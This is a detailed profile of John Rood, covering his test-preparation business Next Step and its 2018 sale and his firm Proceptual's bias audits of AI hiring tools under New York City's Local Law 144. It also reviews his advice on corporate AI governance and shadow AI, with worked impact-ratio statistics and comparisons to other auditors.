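# John Rood and Proceptual: from test preparation to AI compliance

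## The test preparation business Rood built and sold

John Rood is a Chicago entrepreneur who runs Proceptual, a firm that audits automated hiring software and advises and trains employers on using artificial intelligence. He founded it in 2022, after a decade of preparing students for admission exams. A bias audit is an independent auditor's test of whether a hiring tool's results differ by sex, race or ethnicity. AI governance means the roles, policies and checks by which an organisation manages its use of AI. Rood cites his years in testing as preparation for auditing, and he connects the two careers through psychometrics, the study of how to design tests and judge whether they measure what they should.

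Rood earned a bachelor's degree in international relations and political theory at Michigan State University and a master's in political science at the University of Chicago. He had meant to become a professor. He recalled in Think Like Owner's *Business Building is System Building* (2021), a podcast interview, deciding that only the very top graduates in political philosophy would have good careers and that he would not be one of them. He went into management consulting at a small Chicago firm that thought up frozen food products for large manufacturers.

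He had also done some teaching. The Lansing newspaper City Pulse reported in February 2011 that he had worked part-time for a national test prep school while studying in Chicago. Rood named the school on the podcast as Kaplan, the largest company in the industry, and mentioned some time in its corporate office as well. (The dates are slightly off. By City Pulse's account he finished his master's about 2006, and he remembers the Kaplan job as 2007. Little hangs on it.)

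### Tutoring at the price of a class

Rood's main complaint about the big schools was the pace of their classes. In AdmissionsDean's *John Rood, President* (2011), he described classes for the LSAT, the law school admission test, which is scored from 120 to 180. Students starting in the 130s sat beside students starting in the 160s, and the instructor had to teach to someone around 151, so strong students wasted their time and weak ones fell behind. Students with the same total score could also need opposite help, since one might start out good at logic games and poor at logical reasoning, and another the reverse. Nobody got to ask many questions. His complaint had shifted a little by 2014. The 2011 account implied that classes suited only the average student, but Small Business Majority's *Testing 1-2-3* (2014) reports that Rood noticed giant courses lacked the detail to help that student.

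Rood started Next Step Test Preparation, a one-to-one tutoring company, in 2009. It began as a two-person operation teaching the LSAT around Chicago, and by early 2011 it also covered the main business, graduate and medical school exams and the two college entrance tests. Students read the textbook and took practice exams on their own, leaving the paid hours for questions and drills.

Rood differed from other private tutoring companies mainly on price. In January 2011, a 16-hour LSAT package cost $1,299 online or $1,399 in person, and a 24-hour package cost $1,899 or $1,999. These packages worked out to between $79 and $87 an hour, compared with the $150 or more that Rood said large companies charged, and a full package cost about as much as a class. He told AdmissionsDean that the company saved money by not renting classrooms and by relying on referrals instead of heavy advertising. Online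 lessons used video and a shared whiteboard, and the company lent each online student a drawing tablet for diagramming logic problems.

Tutors needed to have taken the exam and taught it before. Rood wanted applicants who had scored high themselves and had a record of raising other people's scores. By 2014, the company interviewed nobody with less than a year's experience and paid 25% to 100% more than other companies' starting rates, according to a staff member's post in Next Step Test Prep's *The Next Step Method to MCAT Preparation*, a thread on a forum for medical school applicants. Because the company paid tutors more and charged students less, its model depended on the overhead savings being as large as Rood claimed.

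The company was small at this point. City Pulse reported that it had 200 students in 2010, and 35 tutors in 18 cities by February 2011. The newspaper gave the usual price as $1,000 to $2,000, which would put annual revenue at roughly $200,000 to $400,000. With about six students per tutor, most of the tutors can only have worked for Next Step part-time.

There is little evidence that the tutoring worked better than a class. City Pulse quoted one satisfied customer, who had raised his score on the GMAT, the business school exam, from 620 to 730. Rood told AdmissionsDean in January 2011 that most students worked online and that, according to the company's data, they improved as much on average as those taught in person. But City Pulse reported a month later that he had launched online tutoring only that January. If that date is right, the company would have had almost no online results to average,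 though the newspaper may have meant a new version of the system.

### From tutoring to medical school exams

Rood described tutoring on Think Like an Owner as "a business with 100% churn", because students come back only if the teaching has failed. He also said that a service firm with no special protection from competitors might sell for a couple of times its yearly earnings, while education companies with their own content and software sell for substantially more. He kept the tutoring but started producing books, software and practice exams, and said the company's eventual value was one reason.

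The choice of exam owed much to luck. An estate agent who was showing Rood office space had sold a flat to a man who used to work at one of the large test prep companies. That man became an adviser, and around 2012 or 2013 he suggested the MCAT, the medical college admission test, to Rood as a market that few companies served well. Bryan Schnedeker, who had taught the MCAT since 2001, joined in 2013 to build the firm's MCAT business.

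The Association of American Medical Colleges, which sets the MCAT, introduced a heavily revised version in 2015 and told every prep company what it would cover about a year ahead. Next Step had no old passages to reuse. In *Session 1*, a Medical School Headquarters podcast episode from about 2016, Rood presented this as an advantage because his writers could work from the new outline alone. By then he had five people working full-time on MCAT content, and at various points another 15 to 20 part-time.

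A free diagnostic test brought students in. Some of them bought a book or a set of practice exams, and some of those buyers moved on to a course or a tutor. The course cost $1,300 and included 12 full-length exams and 11 books. Rood justified the price by saying that rivals charged $2,000 or more for a classroom course and the same for the online version, which cost them less to run. Rood was a critic of classes, and the company responded to that criticism in its own course with a tool that built each student a study plan from the diagnostic test and a short questionnaire. Tutoring still made up most of the business.

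The MCAT is scored from 118 to 132 on each of four sections, for a total between 472 and 528. The association does not publish how many correct answers earn a given score, so Next Step had to estimate the conversion for its practice exams. A staff member explained on the forum that the company set a scale, collected official scores from students who later took the real exam, and adjusted the scale. In the new exam's first summer, students who scored 505 on Next Step's tests were getting official scores of 508 or 509, so the company recalibrated. For percentiles, it used the association's table.

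One student asked why 56% on a full-length exam and 73% on the diagnostic had both produced a section score of 126. The staff member replied that the first meant 33 correct answers out of 59 and the second 22 out of 30, that scores on a shorter test move in bigger jumps, and that the diagnostic was easier. Scores on the official exam are similarly adjusted for differences in difficulty between versions, a process test designers call equating. The staff member was not sure whether the company had rescaled the diagnostic along with the rest.

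This is psychometric work, though informal. It relied on students who chose to report their scores, and the thread gives no sample size or margin of error. An employee gave the explanation, so it is weak evidence of what Rood himself learned about test design.

Rood talks more about process. He had assumed that good tutors would simply know how to teach, but he came to admire the binder Kaplan gave him, which was about six inches thick, with instructions for what to write on the board and which jokes to make. He ran Next Step on the system in *Traction*, Gino Wickman's management manual, breaking yearly goals down into a numerical target each quarter for almost every employee. In IdeaMensch's *John Rood*, he recalls ordering $25,000 worth of books without checking a printed proof and receiving copies with little boxes in place of the exponents.

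Built to Sell Radio's *Escaping the Service Business Trap with John Rood* (2024) puts Next Step's revenue at almost $10 million, with margins of 20% to 40% before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, which implies earnings of roughly $2 million to $4 million a year. The figures come from the notes to an interview with Rood, and Next Step was a private company with no published accounts. They are at least plausible, because the private equity firm that bought in was looking for companies earning $3 million to $15 million on the same measure.

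Around 2016, Rood said that 35,000 people had signed up for some version of the practice tests or materials since the 2015 change, including those who took only the free diagnostic. *Blueprint Acquires Next Step Test Preparation*, an entry in Mergr's database of company deals, instead lists more than 35,000 students served annually. The company may have grown that much by 2018, but it seems more likely that someone reported a running total of sign-ups as a yearly count of students.

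### The 2018 sale

New Harbor Capital, a Chicago private equity firm founded in 2013, funded the buyer. According to PE Professional's *New Harbor Forms Test Prep Platform*, New Harbor first met Next Step in 2015. In late 2016 it separately began pursuing Blueprint Test Preparation, a Los Angeles company that offered courses, self-study materials and tutoring for the LSAT, much as Next Step by then did for the MCAT. It then persuaded the two companies to merge as part of a recapitalisation, a deal that reorganises a company's ownership and debt around new investment.

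The deal closed on April 13, 2018. New Harbor set up a parent company, Blueprint Education Holdings, which acquired both firms and combined them the same day. Deerpath Capital Management lent part of the money, and Mergr's *New Harbor Capital, Deerpath Capital Management and Avante Capital Partners Invest* lists Avante, which provides junior financing, as another backer. New Harbor took a majority of the equity in both businesses, according to Owler's *New Harbor Capital invests in Blueprint and Next Step*. The parties did not disclose terms. Matt Riley, a co-founder of Blueprint, was chief executive there, and Rood became chief operating officer.

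Accounts of the sale name different buyers because they describe different layers of this structure. Rood usually says he sold to private equity, which is where the money came from. Mergr lists Blueprint as the buyer, as does Capstone Partners, the bank that advised Blueprint. Capstone says its client sold itself to New Harbor and acquired Next Step in the process. Blueprint later called the whole transaction a merger. Built to Sell Radio's notes give the buyer as "New Harbour Group", a slightly wrong name for New Harbor Capital.

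Rood stayed for about 18 months. In that time the combined company narrowed its range, and from June 20, 2019 Next Step took no new students for the GRE, the GMAT or three other graduate exams. Prices had moved as well. Kaitlyn Short, in *Next Step Test Prep*, a review from August 2019, listed the MCAT course at $1,599 and tutoring packages from $2,999 to $15,000. The firm that had set out to sell tutoring for the price of a class now charged nearly twice as much for its cheapest tutoring as for its course. (The early prices were for a different exam, but Rood was still making the same promise about MCAT tutoring around 2016.)

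Next Step became Blueprint MCAT in 2020. According to Blueprint's announcement, the company was founded in 2010 solely to produce MCAT materials. City Pulse's profile, written when the company was two years old, contradicts both claims. By August 2021, Rood was looking for an education company to buy and investing in other people's acquisitions.

### *Beyond the Exit*

Rood also wrote *Beyond the Exit*, a book about what happens to founders after they sell. It grew out of his own loss of direction after he left Blueprint, and it draws on interviews with other people who had sold companies. He formally interviewed about 70 founders for the book, but some sources give a figure of more than 200, which includes conversations he has had since it came out. Built to Sell Radio gave the number as 71 in April 2024, before publication, and as 70 in *After the Deal* (2025). Anne-Wallis Droter's *Life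 After Exit* (2025), an article for the business owners' network Entrepreneurs' Organization, uses both "70+" and "200+". Independence by Design's *What Happens After You Sell the Business?* (2025) attributes the larger number to the book and mistakenly describes the company he sold as a marketing company.

Rood's main advice is to plan the next stage of life before hiring a broker, because a sale moves quickly once it starts and leaves little time to think. The plan should also shape the deal, since an owner who wants a clean break may have to accept a lower price, and one who wants to stay needs a buyer who values that. Rood warns, though, that most founders enjoy working in their old company far less than they expected. He is also sceptical of the usual next steps: investing in start-ups often loses money, young founders ignore their advisers, and charity boards may mainly want a large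 donation. The happiest people he met had begun thinking about life afterwards before they sold, while the unhappiest had started a second business almost at once, often one as close to the first as their non-compete agreement allowed.

Rood's seventy conversations are enough to identify recurring troubles and describe them well, but not to estimate how common they are among founders in general, because he did not draw a random sample. Droter notes in a second article that many of the people Rood has interviewed belong to Entrepreneurs' Organization. Founders who found the sale difficult may also have been more eager to talk about it.

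Another problem with the advice to plan early is that cause and effect are hard to separate. People who plan may differ from people who don't in temperament, or in how much choice they had about selling, and a founder who rushes into a second company may do so because he is already miserable. In *Before You Exit*, Droter (2025) describes Steven Kapor, a software founder who accepted an unsolicited offer from a private equity firm on the understanding that he would stay on. The new owners laid him off a few months later. Kapor said he wished he had known Rood's advice. It might have helped him, but planning in advance would not have saved his job.

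## Founding Proceptual and auditing hiring tools

Rood founded Proceptual in late 2022, as New York City was preparing to enforce the first law requiring bias audits of hiring software. In Pulse 2.0's *Proceptual*, an interview from mid-2023, he called himself an AI hobbyist who had noticed growing talk of regulating AI in human resources (HR). He and his advisers expected regulation to create demand for compliance services. He also mentioned his background in testing and said he had led HR and knew how many new obligations HR managers face.

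In that interview he counted ten years in standardised testing, which fits his time at Next Step and Blueprint. Proceptual's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and AI in Hiring* (2023), his slides for an HR webinar, gives 13 years in "testing, psychometrics, and statistical analysis". The higher figure presumably includes his Kaplan job or the years after he left Blueprint.

Vault Innovation Group, a Chicago software developer, built the audit software and a dashboard where clients could track their compliance. In *Proceptual revolutionizes compliance for automated hiring systems*, Vault's marketing coordinator, Crossan (2023), wrote that Proceptual had paying enterprise customers three and a half months after it started. Her post is dated April 6, 2023, so the firm must have started by about the third week of December 2022. She was promoting her own company's work, and she doesn't name the customers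 or say how many there were.

### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules, began enforcing it that July.

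The definition of a covered tool is narrow. Under the final rules, printed with the statute in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), a tool is covered only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A résumé score that a recruiter weighs equally with an interview falls outside the law. The computer must also determine, at least in part, which inputs matter and how much.

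For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = candidates moved forward ÷ candidates who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The audit must compare the sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and every combination of the two. The employer then posts a summary online and gives candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

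The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### How Proceptual conducts an audit

Proceptual's *HR Leader's Guide to New York Local Law 144* (2023) divides the work into five steps, and the company gives a similar account in *Proceptual Reviews*, its listing in the G2 software directory. In the first step, scoping, Proceptual asks HR managers what software they use and gives an opinion on which tools, if any, need an audit. This opinion matters because two employers can use the same product in different ways and only one of them may need an audit, and because Proceptual, as the auditor, has a financial interest in the answer.

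Next, the client supplies its hiring data, and Proceptual cleans it and handles privacy requirements. Rood told Pulse 2.0 that clients had little to do beyond a few management interviews and a simple data request.

The third step is calculation and internal review. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

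A gap like this might still arise by chance. A two-proportion test compares it with the variation one would expect if men and women had the same underlying chance of passing. In this example 125 of the 350 applicants pass, or 35.7%, which makes the standard error of the gap

√(0.357 × 0.643 × (1/200 + 1/150)) ≈ 0.0518

Dividing the gap of 0.10 by this figure gives a z of about 1.93. Significance at the 5% level requires 1.96, so the result falls just short.

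Proceptual's software reports statistical significance alongside the impact ratios, and each figure makes up for a weakness in the other. The ratio doesn't depend on sample size. With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, it would still be 0.75, but z would rise from 1.93 to 2.73. The significance test can detect gaps too small to matter much. If 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,800 of 10,000 women passed, the ratio would be 0.95 and z about 2.9. A z of 1.93 also doesn't show that the tool is unbiased, since a real disparity can easily miss significance in a sample of 350.

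The city's own example shows how unstable the ratio can be in a small group. The tool in it selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. (The group makes up less than 2% of the applicants, so the rules would let the auditor leave its ratio out.)

Proceptual also looks for what it calls excusable differences, such as a high-performing group having more years of experience on average. These differences can help an employer understand a low ratio, though unequal experience may itself reflect earlier discrimination. The employer still has to publish the unadjusted ratio. Proceptual offers a mitigation plan if the client needs one.

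In the fourth step, Proceptual posts the results on a web page it hosts, and the client links to them from its careers page, which the rules allow. Finally, Proceptual supplies wording for the candidate notices and checks that the client has put them in the right place. The 2023 guide promised results in as little as three weeks, and Rood told Pulse 2.0 that the firm usually took less than two weeks. He gave the example of an unnamed national staffing company with New York offices.

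### How much an audit should examine

Rood wanted audits to cover only what the law requires. In its guide, Proceptual promised to follow the letter of the law and not "a preconceived idea of what an 'AI audit' should be". He told Pulse 2.0 that HR departments face perhaps a dozen new regulations a year and want to check this one off the list. He criticised competitors for reports of 50 pages or more that urged clients to take steps the law did not require, such as hiring an AI ethics department. That complaint is fair if the client asked only for help with compliance. But Proceptual's own audits went somewhat past the legal minimum by including significance tests and mitigation plans, which the rules do not require.

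BABL AI, an auditing firm in Iowa, takes a much broader view. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), all affiliated with the firm, sets out audit criteria for disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. The audited company must have someone accountable for bias risks, with defined duties, evidence of having carried them out, and enough influence to change the product. It must also have identified and evaluated those risks. In one such audit, BABL AI reviewed the risk register and meeting minutes of Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company, and took testimony from the people who maintain the register, according to Eightfold's *Responsible AI*.

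Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor needs this context to judge whether the impact ratios measure the right thing. They give the example of a tool that lists candidates across several pages. If recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, the order of the list affects who gets an interview, and the auditor needs to know this before choosing what to count as selection.

Proceptual runs the calculations itself, while BABL AI's framework has the client run them and the auditor verify the evidence, on the grounds that auditors may be too close to their own tests to judge them. According to *BABL AI*, a page on the UK government's website, the firm first questions prospective clients to see whether they have tested their tools enough to qualify for an audit.

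A broad audit can produce a shorter report than the ones Rood complained about. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a soft-skills assessment sold by Harver, has three pages on governance and risk assessment, and its appendix starts on page 18. But Rood did not say which competitors he meant, and he may have seen longer private reports.

Rood is right that the calculations are enough for legal compliance. The statute does not rule out a broader audit, since it requires an audit to "include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact.

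It is less clear how useful the calculations are for detecting bias. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits by 11 auditors in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the applicants with missing data in an audit belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, but 28% could still fall below 0.80 if those applicants resembled the ones with known data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real hiring records, and one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function.

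These findings support BABL AI's view that a table of ratios can mislead without context. But the firm's broader audits did not solve the problem. Gerchick and colleagues cite two BABL AI reports in which a tool passed even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by the firm with a failing result, which may be partly because it screens its clients. An auditor would probably learn more about bias by tracking down the missing data than by reviewing committee minutes.

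### Checking the 2023 guide

Proceptual's guide gets the main duties right: an independent auditor, a yearly audit, published results and notices to candidates. Its biggest problem is its advice on audits arranged by vendors. Proceptual wrote that a tool's vendor "cannot conduct the audit and simply pass on to end users". A vendor can't audit its own product, but it can hire an independent auditor and supply data from several customers, who can then use the resulting audit.

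The city's rules describe an arrangement in which an employer asks its vendor for an audit and the vendor gives an independent auditor data from multiple employers. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on the result without contributing data, but one that already uses it must give the auditor its own historical data. The guide mentions neither option, so a reader could easily conclude that every employer had to commission a separate audit, which was the service Proceptual sold.

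The guide is also wrong that the law has no exemption for businesses hiring remotely. City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, explains that a fully remote job at an employer with no New York office needs neither an audit nor notices. If the employer has offices both inside and outside the city, whether they are required depends on the facts. The city first issued these slides in May 2023 and revised them in June, possibly after Proceptual wrote its guide. Rood's webinar slides made a related mistake by applying the audit requirement to any company hiring city residents. That requirement depends on where the job is, while residence determines who gets a notice.

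Proceptual also made smaller errors. It counted six racial and ethnic groups instead of seven, and it left out the combinations of race and sex, which the city had included in its draft rules in December 2022. It gave the penalty as up to $1,500 per day, per tool, without mentioning the $500 limit for a first violation or the separate violations for missing notices. "Per tool" is a guess, because the law does not make clear whether violations multiply by tool, job posting or applicant.

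### Few employers published audits

Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no audit online might not use a covered tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might have put the audit somewhere hard to find. It might also have sent its notices by email.

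Employers have good reasons to decide that they are exempt. By Wright and colleagues' calculation, the fines for a year of violations come to at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost far more. A published audit might supply evidence for such a case. Rood warned his webinar audience that the audits would be public and might show disparate impact. Some employers publish audits without conceding that the law applies to them. In *Independent bias audit* (2026), the accounting firm PwC posted its results but reserved the right to argue that the law did not cover its tool.

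*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) supports this with interviews of 17 experts and practitioners in the auditing business, conducted between July 2023 and January 2024. The researchers concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, so Rood's simple data request seems optimistic, at least for clients who depended on a vendor's records. The interviewees disagreed about what made an auditor legitimate, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors played.

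Rood told Pulse 2.0 that Proceptual was one of very few firms conducting and publishing audits, but web searches turn up no published audits by the firm. Gerchick and colleagues name eight of the 11 auditors in their collection, in the paper or its references. Proceptual is not one of the eight, but it could be one of the other three. Published audits can also disappear, because employers need to keep a summary online for only six months after they last use a tool, and some overwrite old audits with new ones. The one testimonial in Proceptual's guide comes from the head of Launchways, who called the firm a partner that would take care of his own clients. This does not show that Proceptual did no audits, but the only support for Rood's statements about its audit work is his word and his partners'.

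In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective from July 2023 through June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city relied on complaints to find violations, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the right department.

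The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. DLA Piper expects tougher enforcement, and so does the audit firm DCI Consulting in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both sell services that employers would need more if this happened. The council has since passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

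### Rood's forecasts

Proceptual's guide predicted that more than half of all companies with over 20 employees would probably have responsibilities under the law. That prediction looks much too high. The guide told readers they might be covered if a tool produced a score that allowed ranking, but under the final rules the employer must also give that score decisive weight for the tool to be covered. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although the low number of published audits can't disprove the prediction because nobody knows how many employers use covered tools.

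Rood also expected federal regulation too early. Federal rules in 2023 were "highly likely" according to the guide, and his slides gave the date as late 2023 or 2024. The federal government issued no binding rule on automated hiring in either year. His advice to employers that existing discrimination law applied to their software was better supported. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, settled a case over a system that automatically rejected older applicants.

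Rood correctly predicted that more states would regulate hiring software, but they did so later than he expected and followed New York City's law less closely. He told Pulse 2.0 that California, New Jersey, Connecticut, New York State and Washington, DC were considering very similar bills, and that a few should pass in 2023 and take effect in 2024. None of the five passed a hiring-audit law in 2023. Illinois, which was not on his list, later amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes the amendments as requiring notice and prohibiting discriminatory uses of AI in employment, whereas New York City requires an annual independent audit.

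These mistakes mattered to the business because Proceptual had planned to sell a compliance service for each new law. In a listing on a hiring-software marketplace, it offered help with California's AB 331, a bill that never became law. The same listing advertised staff training and company AI policies, which employers could buy whether or not their state passed an AI hiring law.

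## Advising employers on AI governance

The state laws Rood expected were slow to arrive, and Proceptual widened its business beyond them. In Microsoft Innovation Podcast's *Governance That Accelerates Innovation*, he told the host, Mark Smith, that the firm had expanded over a couple of years from hiring audits into general work on AI governance. Most clients now get a custom programme built on a published framework. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in the last weeks of 2025, because he and Smith discussed an MIT report from that summer and the European Commission's November proposal to delay European rules.

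Some clients call because a law applies to them, but Rood said the most common call comes from a mid-sized company trying to sell to large ones. Large customers send suppliers a checklist of safety and regulatory questions, and AI governance is now at the top. Another typical caller has given all its staff Microsoft Copilot, but its security team has restricted it so tightly that they use the free version of ChatGPT on their phones.

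The point about customers has some outside support. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* lists organisations that should consider certification under that AI standard, including those that want a consistent way to answer clients' risk questionnaires. It also mentions suppliers that Microsoft requires to get certified.

Proceptual still seems to offer hiring audits. In an October 2025 press release announcing AI literacy and safety courses, it described its services as governance, compliance, audits and training. Its marketplace listing, still online in August 2026, offers audits under New York City's Local Law 144, as does its undated entry on G2. The marketplace text looks old, since Proceptual still promises help there with AB 331, a California bill that failed. These sources don't show how many audits the firm now does, and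 Rood spoke of them to Smith mainly as the way the company began.

### How Rood builds a programme

Rood begins with the client's legal duties. A company with substantial business in the European Union has to consider the EU AI Act, which puts heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, and an American company may be subject to state law. *AI Governance*, the law firm Perkins Coie's notes on a 2026 conference, reports that state legislators proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and that a single system can trigger overlapping duties in several places.

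The next step is to find out what customers expect. A supplier that no AI law covers can still lose a contract because it cannot answer a customer's questionnaire.

Someone then has to run the programme. For medium-sized organisations and up, Rood recommends a chief AI officer or an "AI champion". The worst approach he has seen is to give the job to a privacy officer who already works from eight to seven. The person in charge should go round the departments, learn how people actually use AI, compare that with the company's goals, and then draft policies. (Rood called both the legal review and this appointment the first step. The order can't matter much, since somebody has to do the legal review.)

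One champion is probably not enough in a company with dozens of AI tools. In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, an opinion piece from November 2026, Houlihan argues that every use of AI needs its own responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval. Rood's champion could set up such a system but could hardly be responsible for every tool in it.

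Rood prefers using an existing framework to writing one from scratch, and usually chooses between two. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, structured like ISO 27001, the information security standard. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* explains that an organisation must assess the impact of its AI, identify the risks and define which ones it will accept. An outside auditor first checks whether the system's design is ready, then does the full audit.

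Rood calls ISO 42001 certification the global gold standard, but he says it is slow and expensive, and he doesn't start small companies with it. In the United States, he often starts them on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary government guidance that divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST doesn't issue certificates, so a company that follows its framework has to convince customers in some other way.

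Certification was still uncommon when Rood spoke. The consulting firm BCG (2026) announced its own certificate that January and said it was among the first 100 organisations in the world to get one. Each organisation chooses what its certificate covers, so a buyer needs to check that it includes the product on sale.

Proceptual can prepare a client for certification, but the rules for certification bodies bar a firm from certifying a management system it helped build. Larger competitors have also entered the market. PwC Canada (2026) launched an ISO 42001 certification service in February, citing its own survey in which 45% of Canadian chief executives said their organisations had formal processes for responsible AI.

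Whichever framework the client picks, Rood groups the resulting rules under people, data and transparency. The rules on people set out who creates and manages the system. The data rules cover where training data comes from and how the company may use it, including whether it can use one customer's data to improve a product for another. Transparency means telling everyone along the supply chain what they need to know. A developer must give the employer that buys its software enough information to use it properly, and the employer must be able to explain the software to the job applicant or customer.

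Rood warns clients against leaving their AI policies in a binder in a closet. He wants them to keep revising the policies for years. ISO 42001 also requires certified organisations to keep improving their AI management systems.

### Training at three levels

Rood pictures staff training as a pyramid, with the people who build AI, including the chief technology officer, at the top. They usually know the technical material already, so he focuses their training on regulation, governance standards and how to build both into the product.

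Managers and directors, the middle group, learn about safety and about using AI in their own department. Clients who book a safety course often ask Proceptual to use the same visit to show the finance team how to get some value out of AI.

Everyone else is at the base, which Rood estimates makes up about 80% of most organisations. They learn basic precautions, such as not uploading personal information to ChatGPT and checking with someone if a Gmail address invites them to a video call with the chief executive. This is close to the training many companies already give on phishing and data privacy.

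The division makes sense, since a payroll clerk has little use for a lesson on the EU AI Act, but the base may need more than Rood's examples suggest. A recruiter who ranks applicants with software is neither a manager nor a developer, but can do more legal damage than most directors. Rood says that a good system defines who needs which training, which would allow for such cases. No published results show whether people who take Proceptual's courses behave differently afterwards.

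### Where shadow AI comes from

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. Rood told Smith that, in his experience, it happens because companies buy a product and then lock it down. He called this "exactly the opposite" of the cause most leaders would name, which is a company having no AI.

Rood is describing something real. According to Michigan State University's *AI Strategy & Governance*, the description of a course he helps teach, employees have created personal accounts to get around company restrictions. But his explanation leaves out companies that never bought anything, and the MIT report he and Smith discussed suggests there are many.

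Neither man named the report, but Smith's figure of about 5% of companies seeing a real return matches *The GenAI Divide*, which MIT's Project NANDA published in July 2025. Only 40% of the companies in that study had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% reported regularly using personal AI tools for their jobs. So at more than half of the companies, workers used personal tools and there was no official product to lock down. Some of those employers may have allowed this, so it may not all have been shadow AI. Still, the numbers fit the explanation Rood rejects better than they fit his own.

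A survey of marketing staff also gives some reason for doubt. In *ProGEO.ai Survey Finds 75.9% of Marketing Professionals Use GenAI for Work Daily* (2026), the company's marketing chief, Clinton Karr, said that less than half of the respondents' organisations enforced their rules with technical controls. Heavy use of AI is clearly common where there are few such controls. However, the published results don't separate approved from unapproved use, and a written ban without controls could also lead people to use AI on their phones.

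Rood's view probably reflects which companies seek his advice. A company that has bought Copilot and watched staff avoid it has a reason to hire a governance consultant, while one that has bought nothing may not know it has a problem. Proceptual claims more broadly in its marketplace listing that someone in every company is already using generative AI, whether or not HR knows. In both kinds of company, employees want a tool that their employer doesn't provide in usable form, which seems a better general explanation than lock-down alone.

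Criticism of the security team can also be unfair, because the team may restrict a tool simply because it hasn't had time to assess it. In Earley AI Podcast's *AI Security, Shadow IT, and the Governance Reset with Rob Lee* (2026), Lee described security staff vetting new AI tools for marketing, finance, HR and product teams while also changing their own work and writing the company's AI policy. Security teams also have real losses to worry about. According to IBM figures cited in the podcast AI - Beyond the Hype, shadow AI is involved in 20% of security incidents and adds $670,000 to the cost of such a breach.

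### Adoption from below and from above

Rood also thinks that AI programmes ordered from the top tend to go badly. In his telling, a board says it is time to "do AI", the chief executive passes the order to the technology chief, and someone picks usage as the target because it is easy to measure. The company buys Copilot and gives a 30-minute training session at the end of an all-staff meeting. Then 17% of employees use it once. (The number sounds like an illustration, and he gave no source for it.)

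He has seen better results when an enthusiast within a department maps out a workflow and automates one small piece of it. No single project will save $50 million, but the company can do many of them, and its staff get better at finding the next one. He compares adopting an AI product to outsourcing customer service, which nobody expects to run perfectly on the first day.

Rood credited this view to the MIT report and to his own clients. The report does favour letting line managers choose how to use AI while executives remain accountable for the results. Its evidence comes from interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. The sample was not random, and the researchers relied heavily on what executives told them about projects that were often only months old. Such a study can't separate the effect of bottom-up adoption from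 that of capable, enthusiastic staff, who would probably have done well under either approach.

By late 2026, companies seemed to be losing interest in using AI for its own sake. In December, Casovan wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that organisations had gone within 11 months from "tokenmaxxing" (using as much AI as possible) to "tokenminimization" (using it sparingly). Her article supports Rood's complaint about usage targets, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't compare top-down with bottom-up programmes.

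The Michigan State course description seems to take the opposite side. It presents growth driven by ordinary users as the problem, and warns that if senior leaders don't manage the process, the company may lose information, duplicate work and meet resistance. *Enterprise AI for Leaders*, a description of an eight-week University of Chicago course, likewise blames disappointing results on fragmented decisions and unclear ownership. Both universities sell courses to leaders, so they have a reason to stress leadership.

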